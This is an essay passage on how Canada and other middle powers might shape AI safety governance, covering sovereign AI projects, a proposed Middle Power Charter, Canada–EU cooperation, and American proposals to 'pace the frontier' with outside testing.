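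Larger projects add more to the AI race. Apertus or a Canadian model for searching hospital files is too far behind to pressure an American laboratory into cutting corners on safety. Leicht's US$500 billion lab is meant to reach the frontier, so it would have to move as fast as its rivals. The governments funding it would also be reluctant to stop after spending so much.

Smaller projects may even help safety. Testing other companies' models takes engineers who can train and adapt models themselves. A government that can keep its hospitals running without American AI has less to fear when it regulates American companies. Davidson adds that stronger middle powers could press the United States and China to slow reckless development. These benefits require only a fallback, so they are a much better argument for AI latency than for another frontier lab.

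### The Middle Power Charter and Canada's missing foreign policy

Canada has a domestic AI strategy but has said less about how it would influence the superpowers. Marijan argues in *Canada's AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy* that the June strategy treats AI largely as an economic matter and neglects the danger that international competition will push countries to deploy unsafe systems. She approves of the Sovereign Technology Alliance with Germany, but wants Canada to name the international bodies it intends to lead, state its position on export controls and military AI, and talk to countries that do not share its values, as Cold War rivals did.

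Her criticism is fair about priorities, since most of the strategy's money goes to computing power and companies. A foreign policy would also force Canada to make choices that the strategy lets it avoid. Canada wants American data centres, Chinese restraint and European standards that American companies oppose, and it cannot press equally hard for all three.

Before the Canada–EU summit in October, a group of Canadian foreign-policy experts proposed a Middle Power Charter, modelled on Roosevelt and Churchill's 1941 Atlantic Charter. It would commit signatories to defending their independence and cooperating on essential technologies. Tapscott, a Canadian technology writer, wanted it to cover AI governance as well. His *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (2026) proposes an alliance in which each country keeps enough computing power and skill to run essential services alone, so that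 Canada could still function if the alliance collapsed. Members would share research, larger computing facilities and technical standards.

Tapscott accepts that middle powers cannot force American or Chinese laboratories to stop. He wants these countries to license and inspect the most powerful systems, require companies to disclose dangerous capabilities, and agree on limits such as keeping nuclear launch decisions away from AI. These requests are practical, but a country can enforce licensing only on companies that want to sell there, so licensing has the same strengths and gaps as the European law.

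The summit produced an "Alliance for the Future", whose stated aim is "a common prosperity and economic security space". In their Joint Statement (2026), Canada and the European Union promised to work together on sovereign computing, data and models. They also agreed to coordinate on global challenges in the G7 and G20, where they could bring up the safety of frontier models.

### The autumn debate on pacing

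Americans have led the argument over whether to slow AI down. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on governments to "pace the frontier". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed American legislation that would require outside testing, place evaluators inside laboratories and let the government block risky training. President Trump had repeatedly dismissed binding safety rules, but on 9 October his new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models.

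Middle powers have mostly reacted to these moves. When a researcher who had left Anthropic said in September that people in the industry feared AI could "kill us all", Solomon said the Canadian government was following the situation and that solutions existed (BNN Bloomberg, *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears*, 2026). Britain was more active. In October it was preparing to call for international regulation and tougher security around AI, according to a Telegraph report cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

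Tapscott supports pacing but doubts that the companies will manage it by themselves, because even people who worry about safety may feel unable to hold back. Chatham House calls international rules a "non-starter" without the United States and its AI companies. Middle powers therefore have the most to gain from shaping an American scheme while Congress and the White House are still deciding what to include in it.

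They could start by asking to take part in the testing. If American law put outside evaluators inside the laboratories, AISI staff could be among them, with a right of access that did not depend on a company's goodwill. American officials would have reason to agree, because AISI has experienced testers and an allied government is more likely to accept a result its own experts helped to produce. But they might also refuse because they worry about sharing unreleased models, which is why they shut AISI out in September.
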